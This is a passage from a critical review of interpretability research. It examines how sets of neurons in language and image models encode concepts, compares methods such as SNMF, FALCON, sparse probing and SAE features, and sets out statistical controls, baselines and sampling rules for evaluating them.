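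This test also includes a supervised baseline, difference-in-means, which needs examples of the target concept. For each concept, the researchers generated 72 matching and 72 neutral sentences, then subtracted the average activations on the neutral sentences from the average on the matching ones. The result is a direction they can amplify like any other feature.

SNMF scored higher than both kinds of SAE in every layer tested, and it often equalled or beat difference-in-means. The comparison with difference-in-means is more convincing because the researchers trained that method on the concepts SNMF had found, so both methods steered towards the same concepts. The SAEs steered towards different ones, and it may be easier to make a model talk about "resonating" than about the concept behind a random SAE feature.

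All of this happens at the lower end of the scale. These are the combined scores of SNMF in Llama, out of a possible 2:

| Layer | 0 | 8 | 16 | 23 | 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average concept and fluency score | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.45 | 0.31 |
| Standard deviation | 0.12 | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.18 |

A feature rated 0.3 for the concept and 1.2 for fluency would score 0.48, slightly more than the best layer's average. Judging by the standard deviations, some features steer much better than that, but the typical feature has a modest effect.

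Even these scores are inflated, because Shafran and colleagues kept only the best of the 14 combinations of strength and sign for each feature. If a feature has no effect and its average rating over eight continuations varies by chance with a standard deviation of 0.1, the best of 14 such averages will be about 0.17 above the typical one. This affects the level of the scores more than the ranking, because every method was scored on the best of 14 combinations. The researchers could remove the advantage by choosing the best combination using half of the continuations and reporting its score on the other half.

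In early layers, the descriptions used in the steering test came from the tokens that activate the feature, as in the detection test. In later layers, they came from the words whose scores the feature raises or lowers most. A feature described by the words it promotes is more likely to pass a test of whether it promotes them. This applies to all the methods, so it isn't unfair to any of them. But because the two tests used different descriptions of the same feature in later layers, a set of neurons could pass both by responding to one concept and promoting another.

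The judge was also a language model, so Shafran and colleagues compared its ratings with human ones on 50 examples and found a Spearman correlation (a correlation between rankings) of 0.8. With so few examples, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.67 to 0.88. They balanced the sample, presumably so that high and low ratings were equally common, which tends to produce a higher correlation than a typical batch of mostly low ratings would. A correlation also wouldn't show whether the judge's ratings were consistently too high. The check supports using the judge to rank methods, but it doesn't cover the descriptions or the test sentences.

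Shafran and colleagues don't compare a feature with the best single neuron in it, although single neurons can have a large effect. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses questions that require a model to get from a city such as Dallas to its state, Texas, and then to the state capital, Austin. Scaling one neuron in layer 23 by factors from 0 to 2 switched the model's top answer from the capital to the state in most examples. A set of 143 neurons should do clearly better than its strongest member before anyone concludes that the set is the right unit.

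### The weekday neurons

To examine more closely how neurons combine, Shafran and colleagues had a language model write 200 sentences about units of time. They chose this topic because earlier work had found that GPT-2 represents the days of the week in order around a circle. After extracting features from the activations, they ran SNMF again on the features themselves, reducing the number of features each time. In GPT-2 Small, the features for single days merged into broader ones, such as "weekend", and finally into one for all days of the week.

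The features for the seven days of the week share many of their strongest neurons with one another and few with randomly chosen features. Saturday and Sunday also share some neurons that the other days don't have.

The next table gives the full results of amplifying these neurons in GPT-2 Large. Each column stands for one amplified set, either a day's exclusive neurons or the shared core, and each row gives the change in logits for the name of one day:

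| Word | Mon set | Tue set | Wed set | Thu set | Fri set | Sat set | Sun set | Core |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Monday" | **2.0** | −3.3 | −2.7 | −0.9 | −2.9 | −0.2 | −0.4 | 5.8 |
| "Tuesday" | −0.8 | **0.5** | −3.2 | −1.0 | −2.8 | −0.7 | −1.7 | 5.7 |
| "Wednesday" | −1.0 | −2.2 | **2.5** | 0.6 | −2.7 | −0.1 | −1.6 | 5.4 |
| "Thursday" | −1.2 | −2.4 | −2.7 | **4.5** | −1.6 | −0.7 | −2.0 | 5.8 |
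| "Friday" | −0.8 | −2.4 | −4.3 | −0.1 | **1.3** | −0.5 | −0.8 | 6.0 |
| "Saturday" | −1.1 | −3.2 | −3.2 | −1.7 | −1.9 | **2.4** | −0.8 | 5.4 |
| "Sunday" | −0.1 | −2.8 | −2.7 | −0.5 | −2.6 | 0.7 | **2.6** | 4.7 |

Shafran and colleagues say that exclusive neurons promote their own day and suppress the others. The suppression holds for 40 of the 42 entries off the diagonal. The exceptions are Thursday's neurons, which raise "Wednesday" by 0.6, and Saturday's, which raise "Sunday" by 0.7. Several other entries are so close to zero that "suppress" is too strong a word. The balance between promotion and suppression also varies by day. Tuesday's neurons barely raise "Tuesday" and mainly lower the other days.

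Even so, the weaker claim that each set promotes its own day most holds for all seven sets. If the neurons were unrelated to particular days, the probability that the largest value in every set's column would fall on the right day would be about 1 in 800,000. Saturday's set has the smallest lead, 1.7 logits over Sunday, but that still multiplies the odds of "Saturday" over "Sunday" by 5.5. SNMF does not guarantee this result, because it finds features from activations alone, without using information about which words the neurons promote.

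The column for the core is harder to interpret. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, so a rise of 5 or 6 matters only relative to the changes for other words. The table has no rows for "January", "morning" or "piano". If amplifying the core also raised "January" by 5.5, the core would be a set of neurons for time expressions, or for capitalised nouns, and "weekday" would be too narrow a name. The table also has no column for a random set of neurons amplified by the same amount.

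### Parents and children

In an appendix to the study, the researchers looked for the same kind of hierarchy on a wider range of topics. They took 50 everyday nouns, such as "car", from GPT-4o, and the nouns' parts and members, such as "tire", from a database of concepts. Another language model wrote 873 sentences about these. The researchers extracted 500 narrow features from the activations, then ran SNMF on those to get 200 broad ones. They called a narrow feature the "child" of a broad one if it accounted for at least 2.5% of the broad feature's weight, and they kept broad features with at least two children. This left 93 broad features in Llama and 67 in Gemma.

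They then amplified each parent and each child on 20 prompts and noted which words rose most. Coverage is the share of the children's top ten words that also appear among the parent's top 50. For the random baseline, they paired each parent with narrow features that aren't its children.

| | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage, real children | 0.46 | 0.37 |
| Coverage, random features | 0.05 | 0.00 |
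| Diversity of real children's words | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Diversity of random features' words | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Shafran and colleagues consider this strong evidence that the hierarchy belongs to the model and isn't an artefact of SNMF. But much of the coverage could arise because, when SNMF runs on a table of features, each broad feature it finds is roughly a weighted sum of narrow ones. The sum of a tire feature and an opera feature would promote some tire words and some opera words, so it would "cover" both features even though no sensible concept unites them. The random baseline doesn't address this, because a random feature was never part of the sum.

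The diversity scores don't settle the question either, because randomly chosen features are just as diverse. A score close to 1 means that the children promote different words, which the researchers take as a sign that each child specialises in its own sub-concept. A better control would be to build false parents by adding up a few unrelated features and measure how well each false parent covers its parts. If false parents also reached 0.46, this table would provide no evidence of a hierarchy.

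Shafran and colleagues didn't repeat the weekday experiment, in which they amplified shared and exclusive neurons separately, on any of the 160 parents in the wider sample. The most interesting claim, that the model builds specific concepts by adding a few neurons to a common core, therefore rests on seven days in one model. Months would have been an easy second family to test, since the sentences about time were meant to include all twelve. Shafran and colleagues also show merged features for dining, music and other topics, but they selected these by hand from a larger pool.

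Shafran and colleagues also tested no more than 500 features per layer, and they leave it to future work to find out whether the method scales to thousands. Adding features usually improved the detection scores, but it lowered them in layer 12 of Gemma. The researchers suggest that asking for more features than a layer has meaningful concepts may do harm. But with 200 training sentences, the text could limit the number of concepts just as easily as the layer could.

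### Groups of image neurons

FALCON, a method for image networks, forms groups in a simpler way. In *Identifying Interpretable Subspaces in Image Representations*, Kalibhat, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2023) ran the ImageNet validation images through a network and noted which final-layer neurons were strongly active on each one, using a threshold of 16 standard deviations above the mean. When images have exactly the same list of strongly active neurons, that list forms a group. The group counts as interpretable if more than ten images share it and their average similarity, measured with the image-and-text model CLIP, is high enough. A FALCON group therefore works like a logical AND, because it describes the images on which all of its neurons are strongly active.

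The paper's examples are persuasive. One neuron responds to fly agaric mushrooms and underwater corals, and another to rockets and morels. Images that strongly activate both neurons show morels. Images that strongly activate the first neuron and a third neuron show coral reefs.

For networks that share the ResNet-50 architecture but differ in how they were trained, Kalibhat and colleagues report these counts:

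| Training method | Neurons strongly active on at least ten images | Interpretable groups |
|---|---|---|
| BYOL | 25.6% | 281 |
| SimCLR | 21.9% | 293 |
| MoCo | 17.7% | 271 |
| SimSiam | 8.0% | 249 |
| SwaV | 6.0% | 182 |
| Supervised | 0.7% | 91 |

Kalibhat and colleagues conclude that single neurons explain less than 20% of a typical final layer and that groups explain much more. The table can't support this, because the middle column counts neurons that often fire strongly, whether or not anyone can interpret them, and the last column includes "groups" with only one neuron. A neuron also can't belong to a group with more than ten images unless it is strongly active on those images. So at a fixed threshold, groups can help explain neurons that looked confusing alone, but only those already counted in the middle column. To explain others, the researchers would have to lower the threshold,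 as they suggest.

Pairs also look more coherent than single neurons for a simpler reason. Requiring a second neuron to fire leaves fewer images, and the images in a smaller, more strictly selected set are often more alike. A fair comparison would raise the single neuron's threshold until the same number of images remain, then compare the average similarity of the two sets. Kalibhat and colleagues do not report this comparison.

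FALCON's human studies test its descriptions but don't compare groups of neurons with single neurons. In one study, raters saw six suggested concepts per neuron and marked those that fit its images. They accepted 84% of the concepts overall and 95% of those FALCON ranked first. The paper reports that the top five concepts include 85% of the accepted ones, but five picked at random from the six would include 83% on average. In another study, with 115 neurons, raters preferred FALCON's concepts to those of two older methods 86% of the time.

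*NeurFlow* (Cao, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) traces how groups of neurons in one layer feed into the next. It begins with a target neuron and the 50 image patches that activate it most. Then it looks in the layer below for up to 16 "core concept neurons", chosen so that removing them changes that set of patches as much as possible. Trying every combination would take too long, so NeurFlow estimates each neuron's influence from gradients and takes the top 16. It then sorts each core neuron's top patches into clusters and groups neurons with similar clusters. A neuron with several meanings can therefore belong to several groups.

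Cao and colleagues tested the core neurons of 50 target neurons from ten ImageNet classes, comparing each core set with 100 random sets of equal size. They used three set sizes, which made 15,000 comparisons per layer in each of two networks, ResNet-50 and GoogLeNet. The core set almost always changed the target's patches more than a random set did. Masking the core neurons in one GoogLeNet layer also brought accuracy on 50 random classes close to zero, while masking the same number of random neurons had little effect.

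These results show that NeurFlow can find influential neurons, which is what the gradients select for, but they don't test whether the groups stand for concepts. The evidence for that comes from a few worked cases. In ResNet-50, the groups behind the class "bee" included one for pink petals and one for green backgrounds. Images misclassified as "bee" often activated both, and masking either group changed the prediction. Cao and colleagues also compared their groups with those of another method on three classes: bees, bald eagles and great white sharks. They don't report how well a group detects its concept compared with its best single neuron, and neither does the FALCON paper. The best evidence on that comparison in image networks is still from Fong and Vedaldi, who found that a weighted combination did at least as well as the best single neuron for about three-quarters of concepts.

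### Ten million prompts

The largest test of neuron sets so far comes from Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*. They ran ten million prompts through Llama-3.1-8B and recorded the five neurons in each layer that most influenced the next token. They then grouped neurons that appeared together unusually often. A group could span many layers but contain at most 128 neurons.

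They then tested the groups on another ten million prompts. They counted a group as explaining a prompt if removing it clearly changed the prediction and if it could stand in for the rest of the MLP neurons in at least one of its layers, apart from a few that are almost always active. The groups explained 10.3% of the prompts, compared with 3% for a random baseline. The share fell to 3.3% when a single group had to do this for at least twelve layers at once.

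One group of six neurons makes the model choose a word that begins with a vowel after "an". It passed the test on 20,339 prompts, 99.7% of which ended in "an". Shilov and colleagues also checked the reverse on 8,000 prompts that ended in "an", chosen regardless of whether the group had passed on them. Removing the six neurons substantially changed the prediction on most of these. Evidence in both directions is rare in this field, and it makes the description hard to dispute.

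Most of the other groups have been studied less closely. A language model sorted the groups from one run of the search into types, though Shilov and colleagues warn that its labels may be wrong or too broad. It classed 42% of the groups as common phrases, such as "each other", and another 20% as suppressing particular words. Only 9% related to a topic, and these accounted for 3% of the explained prompts. Sets that carry a concept, as the weekday neurons seem to, are therefore a small minority of what this search finds. This may be partly because the method examines only the last token of each prompt and selects neurons for their effect on the next word. It would probably miss a set that recognises a topic early in a sentence and passes the information on.

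## What should a set of neurons be compared with?

In a hypothetical network, one neuron fires for cats and cars, and another fires for cats and trees. The probing dataset has 50 images of each. The first neuron fires on 100 images, 50 of which show cats, so its IoU with "cat" is 50/100, or 0.5. The second neuron also scores 0.5. Both neurons fire together on exactly the 50 cat images, so their conjunction has an IoU of 1 with "cat", even though neither neuron is a cat detector by itself.

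This result depends on which images are in the dataset. Without the trees, the second neuron would fire only on cats and would have an IoU of 1 by itself, so the set would seem unnecessary. The result also depends on how the neurons are combined. If the pair counts as active when either neuron fires, it is active on all 150 images and its IoU falls to 0.33.

A search over sets can also find good matches by chance. A layer of 512 neurons has 512 × 511 ÷ 2 = 130,816 pairs and about 22 million triples. Suppose that a concept appears in 5 of 1,000 images and that each neuron fires on a random 5% of images. Any two neurons then fire together on 0.25% of images, and the chance that they both fire on at least two of the concept's five images is about 1 in 16,000. About eight of the 130,816 pairs will do so. Each of these pairs also fires on two or three of the other images, so its IoU is roughly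 2/7.5, or 0.27. The best single neurons would score only around 0.05, because they fire on so many other images. Comparing the best pair with the best neuron would therefore show a large gain, even though no neuron is related to the concept.

On new images, a pair of neurons that matched the concept by chance is no more likely to fire on it than on anything else, so the gain disappears. Researchers should choose the neurons and their weights on one part of the data, choose the size of the set on a second, and report the score on a third. They could estimate how well the best set scores by chance using shuffled labels, the control proposed earlier for concept formulas.

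### Five comparisons

A set that does well on held-out data still has several rivals:

| Comparison | What a clear win for the set rules out |
|---|---|
| The best single neuron | One neuron carries the concept and the others are decoration |
| Random sets of the same size and activation frequency | Almost any group of neurons would do |
| The same set without one of its members | That member is a passenger |
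| A probe on all neurons in the layer | Much of the information is outside the set (here the set only has to come close) |
| An SAE feature | A separately trained feature captures the concept better |

In the first comparison, the single neuron should be given the same advantages as the set, including a threshold fitted to the same training data. Comparing with random sets matters more for larger sets. In the probes of Huang and colleagues, 16 random neurons did almost as well as 16 neurons with suitable descriptions. The random neurons should also fire about as often as the members of the set. Otherwise, many of them may hardly fire on the test data, which would make the random set easy to beat.

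When researchers remove a neuron from a set, they should refit the weights of the others. Removing either neuron from the cat pair lowers the IoU from 1 to 0.5, so both are needed. A small drop is harder to interpret. If two neurons fire on the same inputs, removing either one changes nothing, but removing both may greatly lower the IoU. Tests of large sets should therefore remove several neurons at once.

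The probe on all neurons gives an approximate ceiling on the set's score. If the probe reaches an F1 of 0.95 and the set reaches 0.70, the set may beat every random group and still miss much of what the layer represents. Comparing the set with SAE features tests whether neurons are the right units. This comparison also needs held-out data, because choosing the best of 32,000 SAE features gives many more chances of a lucky match than choosing the best of 512 neurons.

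### How accuracy rises with the size of the set

A single graph of accuracy against the number of neurons covers the first, second and fourth comparisons. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) introduced a method for drawing such curves, which they call sparse probing, in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*. They train a linear classifier on only k neurons to detect a feature in text, and vary k.

They did this for more than 100 features in seven Pythia language models of different sizes. The features include parts of speech, the language of a document, programming languages, LaTeX markup, compound words such as "social security" and facts about people, such as their occupation. These are the average F1 scores on held-out text for three ways of choosing the neurons:

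| Neurons in the probe | Random | Largest difference in mean activation | Optimal search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.573 | 0.832 | 0.831 |
| 2 | 0.629 | 0.857 | 0.861 |
| 4 | 0.690 | 0.874 | 0.884 |
| 8 | 0.755 | 0.890 | 0.902 |

The middle method ranks each neuron separately, by how much its average activation differs between text with and without the feature. The optimal search looks for the best combination. For the average feature, adding seven more neurons to one well-chosen neuron raises F1 by only 0.06 to 0.07. A single good neuron beats eight random ones. But random sets improve faster as they grow, and the F1 gap between them and the best sets shrinks from 0.26 to 0.15.

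Searching for combinations of neurons scores only about 0.01 higher than ranking neurons one at a time. This may understate the value of combinations, because the search was limited to one minute and to the 50 neurons that ranked highest individually. The random scores may also be too high. For every feature and model, the table uses the layer with the highest score on the test data, so even random neurons had between 6 and 32 layers in which to score well by chance.

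Averages hide large differences between features. In a real counterpart of the cat example, Gurnee and colleagues found three neurons in the same layer that respond to "social security" but mostly ignore phrases containing only one of the two words. Each neuron also fires for many unrelated phrases, sometimes more strongly, but the sum of their activations separates "social security" almost perfectly from all the other word combinations in the data. At the other extreme, a probe for false statements kept improving until it used about 1,024 neurons, when it reached 90% accuracy. The researchers suspect it was detecting surprise at an unexpected word rather than falsehood.

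A probe can improve with more neurons even if the feature isn't spread over polysemantic neurons. For example, each neuron in a probe for "athlete" might respond to a different sport. A given athlete's name should then activate only one of them, whereas the "social security" neurons fire together. But neurons that aren't polysemantic can also fire together. A probe for living female footballers could combine one neuron for living people, one for women and one for football. Distinguishing these cases requires looking at what else activates each neuron.

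The choice of negative examples matters as much here as the trees did in the cat example. One neuron detected the titles of scientific papers with an F1 above 0.95 when the negative examples were random words from elsewhere in the papers. But titles made up less than half of its activations, and the rest were section headings. Random words include so few headings that the mistake hardly affected the score. Testing on more held-out text sampled the same way would not have exposed the mistake.

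F1 can also level off before a set is complete. For compound words, Gurnee and colleagues measured the probe's loss, which reflects how confidently the probe separates the two classes. The loss fell steadily as they added neurons, until adding more didn't help. They suggest that this point may indicate how many neurons the model uses for the feature.

Newer studies draw similar curves for SAE features. *AdaptiveK* (2025) compares probes on the best one, two or five features with a probe on all of them, using five text datasets. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares probes on 1, 20 and 100 features with a stricter set of baselines: the full activations, 20 randomly chosen active features, and the single direction along which the activations vary most. It also removes test texts that appear in the training data. Similar baselines would work well for neurons.

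*ESSI* (2026) uses the curve to decide how large a set should be. For image concepts, it takes the smallest number of SAE features, up to 64, whose probe reaches 95% of the accuracy of a probe on all features. It measures accuracy on held-out images and keeps all patches of an image on the same side of the split. The rule should also require a minimum accuracy. If half of the examples show the concept and the full probe is right 60% of the time, a set passes at 57%, when guessing would be right 50% of the time. Because the held-out images are used to choose the set's size, the final score should come from a third group of images.

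### Switching a set off or leaving only the set on

A probe shows that a set of neurons contains information about a concept, but the network may not use that information. Two interventions test whether it does. To test whether the set is needed, researchers replace its neurons' activations with their averages over many inputs and check whether the behaviour disappears. To test whether the set is enough, they do the same to all the other neurons and check whether the behaviour remains. Averages are usually better replacements than zero, because a neuron's activation may rarely be zero.

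*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* applies both tests to subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. After "The parents", for instance, the model should prefer "are" to "is". The behaviour score m is the logit of the correct verb minus the logit of the wrong one, and the result of each test is

share of the behaviour that remains = (m after the intervention − m with everything averaged) ÷ (m in the normal model − m with everything averaged)

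Suppose m is 4 in the normal model and 0.5 with everything averaged. If m is 3.8 when only the set is left on, the share is 3.3/3.5, or 0.94, so the set is almost enough to produce the behaviour by itself. If m is 0.7 when only the set is off, the share is 0.2/3.5, or 0.06, so the behaviour depends almost entirely on the set.

The researchers chose neurons using 300 pairs of sentences for each of four sentence types and tested them on 40 new pairs. About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect results in both tests, counting a neuron once for each position in the sentence where it matters. Sets of SAE features were not noticeably smaller. Earlier comparisons had favoured SAEs partly because they used the outputs of the MLP layer, which mix the activations of its neurons. Sets of those outputs had to be about 100 times larger.

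SAEs are hard to compare with sets of neurons in these tests because they don't reproduce activations exactly. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), a study of whether such sets are consistent and specific to a task, calculates the SAE's reconstruction error on the original sentence and keeps it fixed during the intervention. Some information about the sentence can therefore survive in the error even when all the SAE features are off. Sets of neurons have no error term, so a fair report would include how much of the behaviour the SAE's error term preserves by itself.

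A set can pass one test and fail the other. It may be enough without being needed if the network has a backup for it, or needed without being enough if it handles one step of a longer calculation. For example, finding the state is only the first step in answering the earlier question about Dallas and its state capital. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* found 257 influential neurons for this question. The researchers picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups. Steering five of the groups changed the model's top answer. When they suppressed the "Texas" group, the model still named state capitals, but for other states. The result fits the proposed steps well, although it comes from one question, with hand-picked neurons and a steering strength chosen for each group.

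The third causal measurement is the effect on everything else. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that fire almost only in French text. Switching off one such neuron in the smallest Pythia model increased its loss on French by 8% on average and hardly affected other languages. In the largest model, the increase was only 0.2%. A single neuron matters less when there are 524,288 of them instead of 12,288, so the size of an effect can't be compared directly across models.

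Switching off polysemantic neurons unavoidably has some side effects. In the cat example, one neuron also responds to cars and the other to trees, so switching off both would also damage the model's handling of cars and trees. That wouldn't disprove the claim that the pair carries "cat", but the damage should be smaller than the damage to the model's handling of cats. It should also be smaller than the side effects of switching off random sets that damage the handling of cats equally. Testing only unrelated concepts, such as music, would miss these side effects. The most useful concepts to check are the ones that activate individual neurons in the set.

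### Describing what activates a feature and what it does

A description can fail these causal tests because it covers only the inputs that activate a feature, and not the feature's effect on the model's output. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, give the example of a feature that activates on sentences about competition in business and finance. Amplifying it makes the model talk about war. Both observations are needed to see that the feature promotes phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

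Gur-Arieh and colleagues compare the usual method, which describes a feature from the texts that activate it most, with two methods based on the model's output. One calculates which words the feature's direction promotes or suppresses, using the matrix that turns the model's final activations into word scores. The other amplifies the feature on 32 random prompts and finds which words' scores change most. A language model then turns each list of words into a description.

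Each description faces two tests:

- The input test resembles the detection test of Shafran and colleagues. The description passes if the feature's average activation is higher on five matching sentences than on five neutral ones, so chance is again about half.
- For the output test, a judge sees three groups of texts, written while the researchers amplified the described feature or one of two random features. The description passes if the judge matches it to the right group, which guessing would achieve a third of the time.

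The researchers tested about 9,600 SAE features from Gemma-2 2B, Llama-3.1 8B and GPT-2 Small, and 2,560 MLP neurons from the instruction-tuned version of Llama. Descriptions based on activating texts generally did better on the input test, and descriptions based on outputs did better on the output test, by as much as 15% to 30%. Combining the two approaches usually worked best. Giving the language model both kinds of evidence at once generally worked better for the input test, while joining the finished descriptions worked better for the output test. The main exception was Llama's neurons, for which descriptions by Choi and colleagues did best on the input test. Those descriptions had been selected for how well they predicted activations.

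The texts from the two random features are a useful control in the output test because they show how often a description would fit by chance. If a method passes 55% of the time and the judge guesses whenever a description doesn't fit, only about a third of the descriptions fit. Gur-Arieh and colleagues call the test fairly noisy and rely on large samples to compensate.

In a manual comparison of 100 SAE features, the input and output descriptions were similar for 41%. For 23%, they covered different aspects that made sense together, and for another 23%, the output description was a more general version of the input description. The remaining 13% had no clear relation. The sample included only descriptions that had passed both tests, so disagreement may be more common among features in general.

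The same distinction applies to neuron sets. The claim that a set responds to weekdays needs a different test from the claim that it makes the model say weekdays. Output descriptions can also suggest inputs that a dataset lacks. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 SAE features that had never activated on the usual text and tried 1,600 prompts based on each feature's output descriptions. The prompts activated 9% of the features from MLP layers and 62% of those from the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. With so many prompts, some features may have activated by luck.

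### Features as overlapping codes

Two recent papers propose different accounts of how a set of neurons could encode a feature. Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025), in *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, argue that each feature has a code, a group of neurons that all perform the same small calculation. To detect "x and y", for instance, every neuron in the code computes

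max(0, x + y − 1)

which is 1 if x and y are both 1, and 0 otherwise. A neuron can belong to several codes, which makes it polysemantic. The codes work as long as no two of them share too many neurons.

Adler and colleagues looked for such codes in networks small enough to inspect completely. One has 16 inputs, 16 neurons and one output, and it learned to answer "yes" if both inputs in any of eight pairs are on. After training, the paired inputs 3 and 11 both have positive weights to neurons 0, 4, 6, 10, 12 and 15. The pair 9 and 13 uses neurons 0, 6, 8 and 14. Neuron 4 responds to four pairs. Inputs 3 and 4 belong to different pairs, and if both are on, they jointly activate only neurons 0 and 4, so the signal is much weaker. Other neurons then push the answer towards "no".

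This network has twice as many neurons as pairs, so it could have given each pair its own neuron, but it learned overlapping codes. The researchers suggest that this is because there are many more solutions with overlap for training to find.

They also compared the codes with random weights. In networks that look for groups of four inputs instead of pairs, they took the neurons that push the answer towards "yes" and counted those with positive weights from all four inputs in a group. With four groups and 64 neurons, each group had about 14 such neurons, whereas random signs would produce about two. As the number of groups grew, the codes shrank, and errors began when the average code fell to about two neurons. This is good evidence that the networks rely on the codes.

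In a larger example, a network with 128 inputs and 128 neurons learned only to detect whether an input contained four consecutive ones. Adler and colleagues read a code for each position directly from the weights, with an average of 12.8 neurons per code. Using only these codes, they found the exact position of every such sequence in 83% of new inputs, averaged over 50 training runs.

The evidence comes almost entirely from networks with a single hidden layer of 16 to 128 neurons, trained on tasks built from simple logic. The paper proposes a way to extend the analysis to deeper networks, but its results there are preliminary. If large models do use such codes, removing one neuron from a code of 12 should have little effect, so removing neurons one at a time would make many members of a real set look as if they contribute nothing.

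### Searching for joint effects

Reing, Ver Steeg and Galstyan (2025), in *Making Sense Of Distributed Representations With Activation Spectroscopy*, make no assumption about the calculation each neuron performs. They reduce every neuron to two states, +1 if it fires and −1 if it doesn't, and multiply the states of the neurons in a set. Then they measure how closely this product follows the network's output. For the cat example, with +1 for "cat" and −1 for "not a cat", the values are:

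| Images | Neuron A (cats, cars) | Neuron B (cats, trees) | A × B | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 cats | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| 50 cars | +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 50 trees | −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |

The strength of a set is the product of its neurons' values times the answer, averaged over the dataset. It is 1/3 for each neuron and 1 for the pair, so the method identifies the pair as the unit that matters. Adding 50 dogs, on which neither neuron fires, changes all three strengths to 0.5, so this measure too depends on the dataset.

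A layer with n neurons has 2ⁿ possible sets, so Reing and colleagues use a search that discards whole families of sets when their combined strength is too low. They also remove redundant neurons, because if two neurons always have the same state, their product is always +1, and adding both to a set enlarges it without changing its strength.

On artificial functions with known answers and up to 100 inputs, their method estimated each input's importance more accurately than the standard methods they tried. They then applied it to a small three-layer network that recognises handwritten digits. Training with more dropout, which randomly switches off neurons, led to smaller sets and more redundancy, as one would expect if the network had learned not to depend on any one neuron.

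The largest test used one layer of RoBERTa, a transformer language model, fine-tuned to recognise emotions in sentences. The search found sets of up to four neurons. The researchers changed the activations of these sets on 6,400 random sentences. For 32.4% of the sentences, changing at least one set altered the model's classification. It is hard to judge whether that is a lot without the corresponding figure for random sets of neurons.

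More importantly, intervening on a whole set of neurons gave a different result from intervening on single neurons in only 0.96% of cases, so the joint intervention rarely revealed anything new. The exceptions show that neurons can interact. In one, the input sentence was by someone who doesn't like horror but enjoys a horror podcast. Changing neuron 700 altered the predicted emotion, but changing it together with neurons 436 and 744 did not, apparently because their effects cancelled out.

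## How many neurons should be tested, and what should the tables report?

To draw conclusions about most neurons in a network, researchers have to test a random sample. Several studies instead chose neurons by how often they fired. Mu and Andreas left out text neurons that fired on fewer than 5% of sentence pairs, and Liu and colleagues chose the neurons that fired most often. Neurons that fire often provide more examples to describe and score, so results for them may not hold for the rest of the layer.

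### Drawing the neurons

A fair draw takes four steps:

1. List every neuron in the chosen layers and record how often each one fires on ordinary inputs.
2. Divide each layer into frequency bands and draw neurons at random from each band. For text, the bands could be more than 10% of tokens, 1–10%, 0.1–1% and less than 0.1%.
3. Publish the list of drawn neurons before searching for explanations or looking at what activates them.
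4. Report a result for every neuron on the list.

Image neurons need different bands, because the usual threshold makes each of them fire on 0.5% of pixels. Researchers could base the bands on the share of photographs in which a neuron fires on at least one pixel.

If the bands differ in size, the final percentage has to weight each band by its share of the layer's neurons. Suppose 80% of the neurons fire rarely and 20% fire often, and 50% of the rare band and 90% of the frequent band have a good explanation. Testing equal numbers from both bands gives a plain average of 70%, but the figure for the layer is 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 90% = 58%.

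The fourth step rules out replacing failures. For example, Oikarinen and colleagues tested MAIA, an agent built on a language model, on 100 neurons in each of two networks. It returned no description for about 10 neurons in one network and 20 in the other, so they ran it again on those neurons. A second run is reasonable, but the table should include the failure rate from the first run. Neurons that never fire should have their own column.

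### The margin around a percentage

Mu and Andreas judged 88 of 128 randomly drawn neurons to be meaningful, or 68.75%. The usual 95% margin for a share p among n neurons is

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

which is 8 percentage points here, so the interval runs from about 61% to 77%. The 128 neurons were a quarter of the layer, and correcting for that narrows the interval to 62–76%.

The margin is widest when p is 50%. At that value, a margin of ten points requires testing 97 neurons, five points requires 385, and three points requires about 1,070. Once a network is large, its size hardly affects how many neurons must be tested. For a three-point margin, about 1,070 are enough even for the 458,752 MLP neurons that Choi and colleagues described, while a layer of 512 needs about 350.

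This margin covers only sampling error. If the judges were too generous, a larger sample would make the estimate more precise but would not remove that bias.

### Neurons that share a layer

A random sample of neurons from one layer is enough to support a claim about that layer, but 1,070 neurons from one layer are much weaker evidence about image networks in general than 1,070 from many layers. Neurons in a layer learned together from the same data, and researchers explain them all using the same photographs and concept list. If the list fits the layer poorly, as the room and street labels did for the bird network that La Rosa and Gilpin studied, most of the explanations will be worse.

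A standard formula shows how much this costs. If researchers draw m neurons from each layer, and the results of two neurons in the same layer have a correlation of ρ, they need

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

times as many neurons for the same margin. Take an assumed ρ of 0.05 and 1,080 neurons. Spread over 24 layers with 45 neurons each, they are worth about 340 independent ones, and the worst-case margin is 5.3 points. With 540 from each of two layers, they are worth only 39, and the margin is 16 points. More layers with fewer neurons each are therefore a better use of the same effort.

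Researchers can avoid guessing ρ by resampling whole groups:

1. Draw networks at random from those in the study, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Within each drawn network, draw layers the same way, and within each layer, neurons.
3. Calculate the percentage again.
4. Repeat this a few thousand times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of results.

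If results differ greatly between networks, this range will be wide. With only two networks, it is unreliable because half of the draws contain the same network twice, so it is better to report each network separately and make no claim about others. All neurons are scored on the same photographs or documents, so these should be resampled too.

### Asking people about more than the top images

Raters usually see only the images that activate a neuron most, so their ratings mostly test recall. *Beyond Top Activations* (CVPR 2026) has raters check explanations over the neuron's whole range and scores them by correlation. This would normally require labeling all 50,000 images in the probing dataset, which would cost about $600 for each explanation of a neuron.

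A small random sample doesn't solve the problem, because most concepts are rare. If 50 of the 50,000 images show the concept, a random 180 have only a one-in-six chance of including any of them. The study therefore chooses most images with the help of SigLIP's estimates of whether they show the concept. An image's chance of selection is proportional to

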